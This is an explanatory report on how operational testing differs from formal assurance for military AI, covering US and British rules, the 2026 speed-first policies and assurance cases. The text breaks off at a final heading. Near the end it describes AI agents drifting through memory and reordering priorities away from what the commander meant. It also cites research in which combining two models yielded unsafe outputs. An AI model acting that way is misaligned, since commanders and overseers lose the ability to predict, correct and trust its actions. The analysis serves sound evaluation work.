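# Operational Testing of Military AI and Formal Assurance Procedures

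## What operational testing and formal assurance each check

Operational testing is the field testing of a complete military system by the kind of people who will use it, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. Formal assurance is the documented procedures an authority uses to satisfy itself that a system is safe, secure, lawful and fit for use. These include certification, risk assessments, legal reviews and permission to run on a network. Armed forces apply both to rifles, ships and aircraft, and now also to artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that picks out vehicles in drone video.

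Operational testing and formal assurance overlap. An operational test ends in a written report, which the official who decides whether to field a system may file with the safety certificate. Some organisations gather all this material into an assurance case, a structured argument that connects claims about a system to the evidence for them. Operational testing differs from the other procedures in that it requires users, terrain and somebody playing the enemy, whereas a safety engineer can complete a hazard assessment at a desk from drawings and laboratory results.

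A system can therefore have complete and truthful paperwork and still perform badly when a tired crew uses it against an opponent who wants it to fail. This raises three questions: how developers and officials can satisfy every procedure but miss what happens in use, how testers can design an operational test that would catch the problem, and what evidence would show that somebody has checked real performance.

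### One invented tool, from contract to field

Suppose an army wants software that processes video from a small drone, draws a box around each vehicle and labels it as a tank, a truck or a civilian car. An operator looks at the box and decides whether to pass the vehicle's position to the artillery. The tool and its figures are hypothetical. The steps follow American practice, because most of the public evidence is American, and several of them run in parallel.

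The contract defines what "works" will mean to the company. The army's buyers specify that the software must correctly label 90 per cent of armoured vehicles in daylight video from up to two kilometres away, within two seconds, on a standard laptop. Each number is a guess, made well in advance, about what an artillery unit will need.

Developmental testing then checks whether the company has delivered what the specification describes. Engineers run the software on images with known answers, find errors, fix them and try again. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes this work as a check on technical performance and compliance with the contract, from single components up to the integrated product. To test an AI model, the engineers need an independent dataset, which the developer has never seen and which shares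 no items with the training data. Otherwise the model may score highly only because it has memorised its training examples.

A test is not operational just because soldiers use the system in it. The Department of Defense (2023) tells programme managers to include actual operators in developmental testing too, and to have them work through whole missions in a controlled environment to find interface problems early. The important difference is that developmental testers choose the road, the weather and when the tank appears.

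The software also needs security accreditation to run on a military network. The Pentagon calls this permission an authority to operate. Security staff look at how an intruder might get in, who can alter the model file and how fast the company repairs known flaws. An official weighs the remaining cyber risk before signing. This process does not check whether an object the model labels "tank" is a tank. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology* lists a faster authority to operate among the provisions of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026.

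Safety certification covers ways the system could hurt its own side or bystanders. For example, the drone's battery might catch fire, or the software might freeze and leave an old box on the screen as though it were live. Safety engineers list such hazards, rate each by severity and likelihood, ask for fixes, and find an official with the authority to accept the remaining risk. A crew believing a wrong label is also a serious hazard, but engineers can reliably estimate its likelihood only if someone has measured how crews behave.

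Military lawyers decide whether the law of war forbids the weapon, either in itself or in the way the army means to use it. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must carry out this review under Article 36. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. The lawyers depend on what the engineers tell them. If they hear that the tool labels nine armoured vehicles in ten correctly and that an operator confirms every target, their assessment will assume that both claims are true.

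Then comes the operational test. An ordinary artillery unit gets the tool and the ordinary amount of training, and uses it for several days and nights against soldiers playing the enemy. The opponents drape nets over their tanks, park them among trucks and jam the drone's radio link. The operator is short of sleep and has two other radios to answer. Testers record whether the guns engage the right vehicles soon enough to matter, and what else they engage. Contractors and government engineers share the developmental testing, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains, but the government runs the operational test. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the audit agency of Congress.)

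The certificates help a programme enter operational testing but do not replace it. The Department of Defense's standing instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires officials to review the developmental results, the system and safety certifications and the unresolved technical risks before an operational test begins. The system also needs another certificate, for exchanging data with other systems, before it is fielded.

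Finally, an official who is not a tester decides whether to field the tool, considering cost, schedule and the demands of units in the field along with the test results. The decision can fall between full approval and rejection. The army might issue the tool for daylight use only, or send it back to the engineers. In the traditional Air Force sequence that the National Academies committee describes, a system that fails its operational test returns to developmental testing.

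### Effectiveness and suitability

Operational testers judge a system against two standards. The first is operational effectiveness, which the Department of Defense defines by how well "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions despite enemy action, crowded airwaves and legal limits on where forces may operate. An accurate model is therefore not effective if the unit using it misses its targets.

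Operational suitability concerns whether people can keep the system working in the field. Its definition includes reliability, maintenance, safety, logistics, manpower, training, documentation and the human-machine interface.

The invented tool can meet its specification in full, with every signed document accurate, and still fail on both effectiveness and suitability. Suppose it labels 93 per cent of armoured vehicles correctly in the developmental test, three points more than the contract requires. In the field, the opposing tanks sit under nets along a tree line, and the software finds only a third of them. It also marks farm tractors as tanks, and every false box wastes half a minute of the operator's time. By the second night the operator has stopped checking and accepts whatever appears. The tool fails on effectiveness because the guns fire later than they did when the crew used binoculars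 and a map, and they sometimes fire at tractors. It fails on suitability because the laptop overheats every few hours and only a company engineer knows how to reload the model.

### The Sergeant York and the independent test office

The Sergeant York was a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun that the US Army was buying in the early 1980s. In a six-month test against the contract, it met 141 of 163 specifications, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). But it did so poorly in the operational test that finished in June 1985 that the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, judged it ineffective in air defence. The office also judged it unsuitable for combat because it was too seldom ready for use.

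The parallel is imperfect because the contract test had given some warning. Army evaluators thought seven of the 22 missed specifications particularly significant. Still, *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that after the cancellation the manufacturer said the gun had met the Army's contractual specification. Its warranty covered performance only under the controlled conditions of a developmental test. Time reported that Congress, too, would judge the gun by its contract, releasing more money only if the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, certified that it met the contract's performance specifications. Weinberger instead cancelled the gun and suggested that its cannons had never had the range to hit Soviet helicopters carrying modern missiles, a problem that meeting the specification would not have solved.

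The Army read the same operational test differently, judging that the gun had done significantly better than the weapon it was to replace, with some shortcomings left to correct. Both judgements could be honest, but the Army had spent years on the gun and wanted it. A defence secretary who heard only from the Army would have missed the other judgement.

In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to report operational test results, and the services set up test commands independent of the developers, according to an earlier National Academies history. Congress went further in 1983 and created the test office. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), it did so after reports that the officials who bought weapons had conflicts of interest in overseeing operational tests, and that poorly performing systems were reaching the forces as a result. The Sergeant York was one of the programmes that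 prompted this concern. The Pentagon had approved its production before the 1983 law passed, although GAO later testified that a check test begun in November 1981 had indicated that known deficiencies remained. GAO also found too little operational testing before production on the B-1B bomber and two missile programmes, and found that data sheets sent to Congress omitted or misrepresented test results.

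Even small requirements set by an outside test office can expose faults in a weapon. When the Army tested the Javelin anti-tank missile, the office required troops to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. Missiles that soldiers had carried failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness on a restraining pin. After more than 50 design changes, the Army argued that technical tests gave enough assurance, but the office insisted on another operational test. GAO describes both cases in its 1997 review of 13 weapon systems. It also notes that service officials often thought the extra testing was unnecessary or unrealistic given their resources.

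### What the statute requires, and of whom

Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational test and evaluation as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions" of weapons, equipment or munitions, to determine whether they are effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. Both phrases affect how tests are run. For a radar upgrade to the AWACS surveillance aircraft, GAO reports, the test office insisted on a cross-section of ordinary aircrew and on actual Soviet and other threats. People from the engineering and developmental flights could not serve in the test crews.

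Section 139 also protects the office. The President appoints the director, who must be a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director may speak to the defence secretary without anyone's clearance and may only advise on developmental testing. Congress amended the section in December 2025, and the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* now requires the director to align operational testing with the objectives of the acquisition system, but the amendment did not change the definition of operational testing.

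Section 4171 of the U.S. Code bars a programme within its scope from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until it has completed initial operational testing. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or the analysis of programme documents does not count, so testers may use models alongside a field test but not in place of one. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test unless the Pentagon plans for them to do the same work in combat. The director approves the test plan in writing, and after the test reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". The final decision on full production must wait until that report arrives.

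The statute requires an operational test and a report to Congress, which ensures that the people who decide on production have been told the results. It sets no passing standard, so production may go ahead even if the report is damning. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, published by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites the F-35 fighter, which went forward despite reports of serious deficiencies.

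The production bar applies only to major defence acquisition programmes that buy a major weapon system, certain large subprogrammes of these, and elements of the ballistic missile defence system. Whether something counts as major depends largely on its cost. The director can designate further programmes, which triggers the duties to approve the test plan and to report, but designation does not make office software a weapon system, so the production bar still does not apply to it.

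The statute probably wouldn't cover the invented labelling tool unless the army bought it as part of a much larger weapon. Pentagon policy is broader and would still call for some operational testing. For software, the Department of Defense lets the service's testers choose between a full initial operational test and a lighter assessment, depending on how critical the release is to the mission. If the programme is on the test office's oversight list, that office must approve the choice. Urgent purchases can leave part of the evaluation until after deployment. The test office's staff has been much reduced since 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff there said the services might use another fast route, the "middle tier" of acquisition, to avoid some operational testing.

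The few examples of military AI known to the National Academies committee, including the Pentagon's image-analysis effort Project Maven, were added to systems already in service, outside the usual acquisition process. The committee doubts that the traditional sequence of developmental testing, operational testing and then fielding suits AI at all. It is certain that a fielded model will meet conditions missing from its training data, and it expects engineers to keep retraining the model in response. Each retraining produces software that no unit has yet tried in the field.

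## What the written rules require, and what they leave out

A programme can satisfy a testing rule by writing a document such as a plan or risk assessment, by running the model on stored data in a laboratory and reporting a score, or by having testers watch soldiers use the system and record what happens. It matters which of these a rule demands, because only watching soldiers use the system gives direct evidence of what the operator of the hypothetical labelling tool does on the second night.

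### The Pentagon's test manual for AI

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the head of the Department of Defense's test office approved in December 2024, is the most detailed of the American texts. It covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how well a weapon destroys its target. The manual applies to programmes on any purchasing route, including the fast ones.

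The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on a training set and tune it with a validation set drawn from the same population of examples. They share a test set with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way, and this set may also come from that population. Only the testers hold the independent test dataset, which must contain examples both like and unlike the training data. For the labelling tool, the shared test set could be more daylight video from the same proving ground, but the independent set would also need something new, perhaps tanks under nets or in snow.

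Testing on a withheld, independent data set does not require an operator. The set may contain real data, synthetic data or both. The resulting score is far more credible than the contractor's own, but it is still a laboratory score. The manual also suggests that testers measure how closely their data match the environment where the system will operate. For a weapon, that environment includes an enemy who may change camouflage after the testers have finished collecting data.

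The manual says operational testers "may" test the model by itself. Once the model is part of a larger system, their evaluation "must" cover how it interacts with the other components and with the human-machine team, meaning the operators and the AI considered as one unit. Test agencies have to examine whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions its designers expected, and "the user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". The operator of the labelling tool had stopped recognizing and reacting to such behaviors by the second night. Documents can't establish this ability, so testers have to put a user in front of a system that behaves unexpectedly and see whether the user notices in time. The manual allows some of this testing in simulators, which are safer and cheaper but may not reproduce the cold, noise and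 fear of real operations.

Other parts of the wording are looser. Testers must evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but a crew that completely trusts a bad tool also has confidence in it. Psychologists call this automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. The manual describes workload as a measure of how much work the system can handle. Elsewhere it counts the human as part of the system, so a conscientious tester could include the operator's workload, while a hurried one could count only the images processed per minute. The manual mentions cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, but as a way to inform the system's development.

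Manual 5000.101 sets no pass mark either. It does not specify a minimum number of operators or a period of continuous use, or require testers to compare a unit that has the tool with one that lacks it. Some of these omissions are sensible, since no single number would suit both a minehunting robot and a labelling tool. But the quality of the evidence then depends on each programme's test plan. Two programmes could both comply even if one tested its tool with forty tired soldiers for a week and the other with four rested ones for an afternoon.

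The manual requires testing to continue after fielding for models that engineers keep retraining. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan and a list of measures that testers will recheck as sensors, data and threats change. Testers are to support automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. They must also make it possible to promptly detect data drift, which occurs when the data a model receives in use diverge from its training data.

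Even with a monitoring plan in place, drift alerts can detect that the trees have lost their leaves but miss that operators no longer look at the boxes. The manual also leaves the programme manager to write the criteria that trigger a new operational test. Programme managers answer for cost and schedule, so they have a reason to set the trigger high.

### The systems the manual excludes

Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the labelling tool does. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which includes chatbots and other systems that produce text or images. The test office said it would update the manual when procedures for testing these systems had matured.

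The Pentagon's directives website still carries the original edition of 9 December 2024, which contains the exclusion. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, presented that edition as current policy in mid-2025. Oddly, given that exclusion, the manual tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as a fault in generated content.

In 2024 the exclusion was an admission that nobody had settled how to test such systems. Since then the Pentagon has distributed them widely. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which offers generative models to the department's three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, which the White House's *President Donald J.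 Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists among the administration's achievements.

Some operational testing rules still apply to generative AI. The statute covers major weapons, including those that contain a language model, and the Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing still applies to the programmes it covers. But the requirements written for AI do not apply to generative AI. These are the independent test dataset, the check on whether users notice unexpected behaviour, and the monitoring plan. An office that buys a chatbot to summarise intelligence reports can skip all three without breaching the manual.

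The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published two months after the manual, fills some of the gap, but it is advice for developmental testers, not a requirement for trials with ordinary units. The Pentagon's developmental-test office also concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging. A chatbot, for example, accepts any sentence a user can type, so engineers cannot list its possible inputs the way they can list the kinds of vehicle a labelling tool might meet.

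### The directive on autonomous weapons

Another rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers any weapon that selects its own targets, whatever kind of AI it contains. The directive dates from 2012. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to a March 2026 primer from the Congressional Research Service. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

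On paper, Directive 3000.09 requires stronger evidence than any of the other texts. Programmes must establish, through developmental and operational tests, that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended in realistic surroundings against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. After a software change, testers repeat earlier tests to check that the new version has not broken a safety feature. The 2012 edition already named "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time. Such failures are hard to find in tests that do not involve operators.

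The directive requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it fits an exemption. The exemptions include certain operator-supervised defences that protect ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The Pentagon statement in Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapon system directive* presents this approval as an addition to normal testing and oversight. The approval is a written decision, and it is only as reliable as the test results the officials review.

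The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programmes through the process. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the changes clarified the policy but imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, said the Pentagon was serious about having a process but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

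The labelling tool does not count as an autonomous weapon, and so needs no senior review, because it fires nothing and an operator approves each target. If a tired operator accepts every box, the guns will in effect engage whatever the software selects. The tool's classification would still not change, because the directive classifies a weapon by what its designers intend the operator to do. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring tools of this kind within the directive.

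An update may settle the matter. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, ordered a new version within 90 days of 5 June 2026 (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. In July the update was still pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten the definitions.

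### British policy and legal reviews

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, applies across the ministry and the armed forces. JSP 936 turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers who are accountable for responsible AI, and project teams must assess and record the ethical risks of what they are building. It also covers verification, safety, security and how people and AI work together.

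JSP 936 governs a project over its whole life. Its most definite requirements are for appointments and documents, and it is not a manual for running field trials. A good project team would want to watch users before signing a risk assessment, but a weaker team could write a plausible one from the supplier's test results. An official might not be able to tell the two assessments apart unless they explained where each claim came from.

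The rules for legal reviews leave even more to the reviewers. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break international law. The article prescribes no method or test and does not require the state to publish the result. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, reviewers should judge the weapon by the normal use they expect at the time of the review. That standard is reasonable for a rifle, but it leaves lawyers reviewing the labelling tool to rely on the instructions.

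The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in its 2006 guide to these reviews, advising states to consider test results and to review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function. This advice is not binding, and it is hard to apply to AI. A retrained model may identify different vehicles than its predecessor did, even though the screen looks the same. Each government must decide how much retraining makes a new weapon, and whether software that only recommends targets counts as a "weapon, means or method of warfare". An Article 36 review produces a written legal judgement, which may rest on laboratory scores or a field trial, but the article requires neither.

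### Why security accreditation does not measure accuracy

Security accreditation is the easiest approval to misunderstand, because "authority to operate" sounds like a judgment of the whole system. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts accreditation with a capability evaluation, which determines whether and under what conditions a program does what its vendor claims, and how it fails.

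A system can do well in a security review and badly at its task, or the reverse. A model that gives every vehicle the same label poses no danger to a network if nobody can tamper with it. The labelling tool's accuracy could fall from 93 per cent to 30 without changing anything that security reviewers examine. But an excellent model may fail to get accreditation because its supplier is slow to repair security flaws.

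For example, the Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) allowed colonels, navy captains and their equivalents to grant the authority to operate for small drones, provided the drones stayed on closed networks cut off from the Pentagon's own. Under that condition, a drone can do little harm to the department's networks, and an officer without a cyber staff can reasonably accept the remaining risk. However, the condition does not affect whether the drone finds its target. The memo also let these officers test and train with the drones, so some may well learn how reliably the drones find targets, but a signed authority to operate is not evidence that an officer has checked this.

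Security and accuracy overlap in one case. An intruder who alters the training data or the model file can make a model mislabel tanks, so a reviewer who blocks that access removes one cause of wrong labels. But an enemy can also cause wrong labels by covering tanks with camouflage nets, which requires no access to the data or the file.

Accreditation also applies to a particular version. Reviewers usually examine a fixed configuration, and Kane and Chaudhry point out that a model that changes every few months may be obsolete before its paperwork is approved. They would normally give such models provisional accreditation, with continuous monitoring instead of a single inspection. That is a sound remedy for the security problem, but it does not address accuracy.

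### The rules that favour speed

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that changed the priorities around all these rules. (The administration has used that name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) According to GovCIO Media, the strategy directs the department to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Both measures depend on the pace of delivery, and neither would show whether a unit using the new tool hits more of the right targets.

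The strategy calls for the department to deploy frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, within 30 days of their public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes this as a criterion for choosing suppliers. A month is long enough for a good set of laboratory tests but very short for an operational test, which can begin only after a unit has received the tool and learned to use it.

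The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The law firm lists accreditation, testing and certification among the areas these waivers cover. Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09 are both Pentagon policies, so the board can apparently waive much of what they require, though this does not show that it has waived any tests. It cannot waive the statutory ban on full production before initial operational testing, but that ban probably covers few AI tools.

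Congress could put some requirements beyond the board's authority by writing them into law. In the summer of 2026, a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The 2026 strategy redefined "Responsible AI", a term that the test manual relies on. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate whether a system is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and refers them to the Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit for the details. In the older guidance, Responsible AI was the department's approach to building and using AI in line with those five principles. Under the new strategy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, it means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. An army can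 reasonably care about what a supplier permits, but this doesn't affect whether the model's answers are right. Officials say that projects do not always follow even the older guidelines closely, as Eisner (2026) wrote of the same audit in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

Memorandum 11 followed in June and extended the policy to the intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. That is a fair account of the emphasis, though the memorandum includes more on assurance than it suggests. One of the memorandum's four "pillars" requires that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The memorandum defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions,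 which is a demanding standard.

The definitions all describe the machine. Controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, comes closest to involving people, because someone has to do the monitoring. But the memorandum does not require anyone to find out whether operators can do it. The same pillar also uses "assure" in a second sense, requiring contracts to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade a system that troops depend on. An agency could make great progress on this kind of assurance without testing anything.

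Memorandum 11 mostly requires documents. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security. The Pentagon's share goes through the director of the National Security Agency, whose expertise is in codes and cyber security. The memorandum does not mention the test office. It also calls for an AI test range, if money is available, and a training curriculum that covers the limits of AI systems. These could lead to testers observing operators as they use the systems, and a good test range probably would, but the memorandum leaves that to whoever writes the methods.

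Memorandum 11 orders agencies to revise their purchasing so that they can adopt the most advanced models rapidly, but it sets no number of days for any model. Kane and Chaudhry therefore wrongly attribute the one-month deployment rule to the memorandum as well as to the January strategy.

### The argument over delay

Officials regard slow approval as a danger to troops. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in a January speech that barriers in accreditation, testing and contracting "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In its memorandum, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for holding back adoption while competitors pressed ahead with their own military AI. It wants to close the gap between the models available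 to the public and those available to national security staff.

The case is strongest where the threat changes quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept a slow bureaucracy in the face of a fast-moving threat. If a base faces a new type of drone this month, a defence approved next year comes too late, and the delay for testing leaves soldiers exposed.

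Even the critics accept much of this. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. They report that obtaining a single authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, and that in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers nobody reported a time under six months. If a supplier releases a new model every few months, the model soldiers receive after that wait will be several versions old, and they may have a better one on their own phones.

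These figures concern security accreditation, however, and do not show how long operational testing takes or how many useful tools it has delayed. Hegseth's list of barriers groups the two together, so an argument that is well supported for accreditation is applied to testing as well. Kane and Chaudhry would separate them, with faster accreditation and an independent evaluation of capability that is required no matter how fast accreditation becomes. They would keep a model out of a targeting cell until testing had demonstrated its accuracy against that of human analysts.

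Early fielding works well as a test when users can see the mistakes. A defender of speed could cite the phrase "rapid experimentation and validation" in Memorandum 11 and argue that early fielding is more realistic than any exercise, since soldiers who use a tool every day will find faults that engineers miss. A clerk soon notices if a chatbot invents a regulation, but an artillery crew that fires at a tractor 15 kilometres away may never learn what it hit and will record another tank. Learning from use depends on somebody checking the outcomes, which is much of what an operational tester does.

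The critics also argue that evaluation helps adoption, because operators bypass tools they do not trust. The Pentagon used to make a similar argument. In its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, as GAO describes it, the department said that trust would overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. This argument has some merit, but it assumes operators will notice when a tool is bad. Kane and Chaudhry themselves warn that fluent, precise recommendations encourage operators to defer too much. If they are right, an untested tool might spread through the force very quickly, and high adoption rates would not show whether it worked.

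Some testing rules could change without weakening the evidence. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since a failed trial of an uncrewed vehicle does not put a crew at risk the way a failed aircraft test does. Testers could then run more trials in less time. CNAS also cautioned that a system's technical measures may not correspond directly to its operational performance, so the time saved would be best spent on trials with users.

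How much testing a tool needs depends mainly on how people will use it. Thirty days may be ample for testing a tool that drafts supply requests, but nominating targets is a very different use. A general-purpose model can do both, and the 30-day period starts when the company releases the model, before anyone has decided how a particular unit will use it.

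## Why a system can pass every procedure and still fail in use

A programme that follows all the rules produces a file of test scores, certificates and signed risk assessments. Each document records what somebody found under particular conditions. The official who decides on fielding needs to know how the system will perform later, with other people and in other places. Somebody has to use the documents to argue how it will perform under those new conditions, and a programme can complete every procedure without anyone doing so.

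### The missing argument

An assurance case explains in writing why a system should be considered acceptable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument explains why test observations support a claim about the system in the field.

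For the labelling tool, the claim might be that an artillery unit equipped with it engages the right vehicles in time. The evidence is a score of 93 per cent on daylight video. To infer the claim from the score, the army has to assume that battlefield video resembles the test video, that the laptop runs the model the engineers tested, that labels arrive soon enough for the guns to use them, and that operators notice most of the wrong ones. These assumptions may be true, but the engineers measured only the score, and the signed file would look the same if all of them were false.

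A safety case is an assurance case about safety. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has to explain why the information it presents gives enough assurance in a given operational context, so a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices does not qualify. Critics cited in the paper object that adequate cases are very hard to write and review, so a poor one can create a false sense of assurance.

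This happened with the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturers had already written a safety case which concluded that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, described how they did it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The manufacturers took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session, when 40 per cent of the risks were still open or lacked proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

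The Nimrod safety case looked complete, but a reader who checked it risk by risk could have found the open items. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance. He also found that people wrote these cases to show that equipment was safe, when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. He quotes Tim Kelly of the University of York, who described the aim of producing a document as "the biggest bear-trap". The accident shows that a large organisation can accept a safety case without anyone testing its argument, though it isn't evidence about how people use AI, because a technical fault killed the crew.

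Engineers call a doubt that would undo an assurance argument a "defeater". *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that teams systematically search for defeaters and record them, because people building a case for a system tend to interpret the evidence in its favour. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives examples about small drones. One is the claim that a drone is safe "because it has passed all standard safety tests", which ignores any failures in real conditions. Another is the inference that if a fixed-wing drone completed a mission somewhere, a quadrotor will too. An engineer who assumes that a retrained model will perform as well as its predecessor makes much the same mistake.

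### What testers assume about the system

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice depends on. They then compared these assumptions with the properties of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources, operate other software, remember earlier work and delegate tasks to other agents. Armed forces are already buying such systems. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for the system.

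The review found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

| Group | What established methods assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent puts together its own sequences of actions, so similar requests can lead to very different ones |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides during the mission which sources to consult |
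| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms stays fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Accumulated memory alters behaviour while the software version stays the same |
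| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, sometimes away from what the commander meant |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that no test of a single agent included |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to intervene | The agent is opaque, changes over time and works fast |

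In one illustrative scenario, an agent maintains a group of warships' shared picture of nearby ships, aircraft and submarines, and decides for itself which radars, sonars and allied reports to query. When the watch changes, the incoming officer inherits the picture. The agent carries forward its own inferences from earlier data and does not distinguish them from observations, so an officer might see a contact marked as a fishing boat and not know whether anybody had looked at it. After some weeks, the agent's memory has made it behave differently from the agent that passed the test. The version number is the same, so no rule requires a retest. Wiping or freezing the memory would restore the tested system but remove the continuity between watches that the navy wanted.

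In another scenario, an agent at a headquarters tracks which units are ready and recommends where to send them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and reassigning the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts recommendations by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one. When the fighting intensifies, the agent produces more recommendations and officers have less time for each. Approval rates are then hard to interpret, since officers may approve nearly everything either because the agent is reliable or because they have stopped reading. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record when officers reject a recommendation, and why.

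These scenarios are untested illustrations. The researchers inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and they note that classified programmes may have solved problems that look open in public documents. For composability, they cite some experimental support from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who found that an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone. Because the attacker chose that combination, the result does not predict how often a military system would fail, but it does show that certifying two models separately does not establish that they are safe together.

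### Which claims survive

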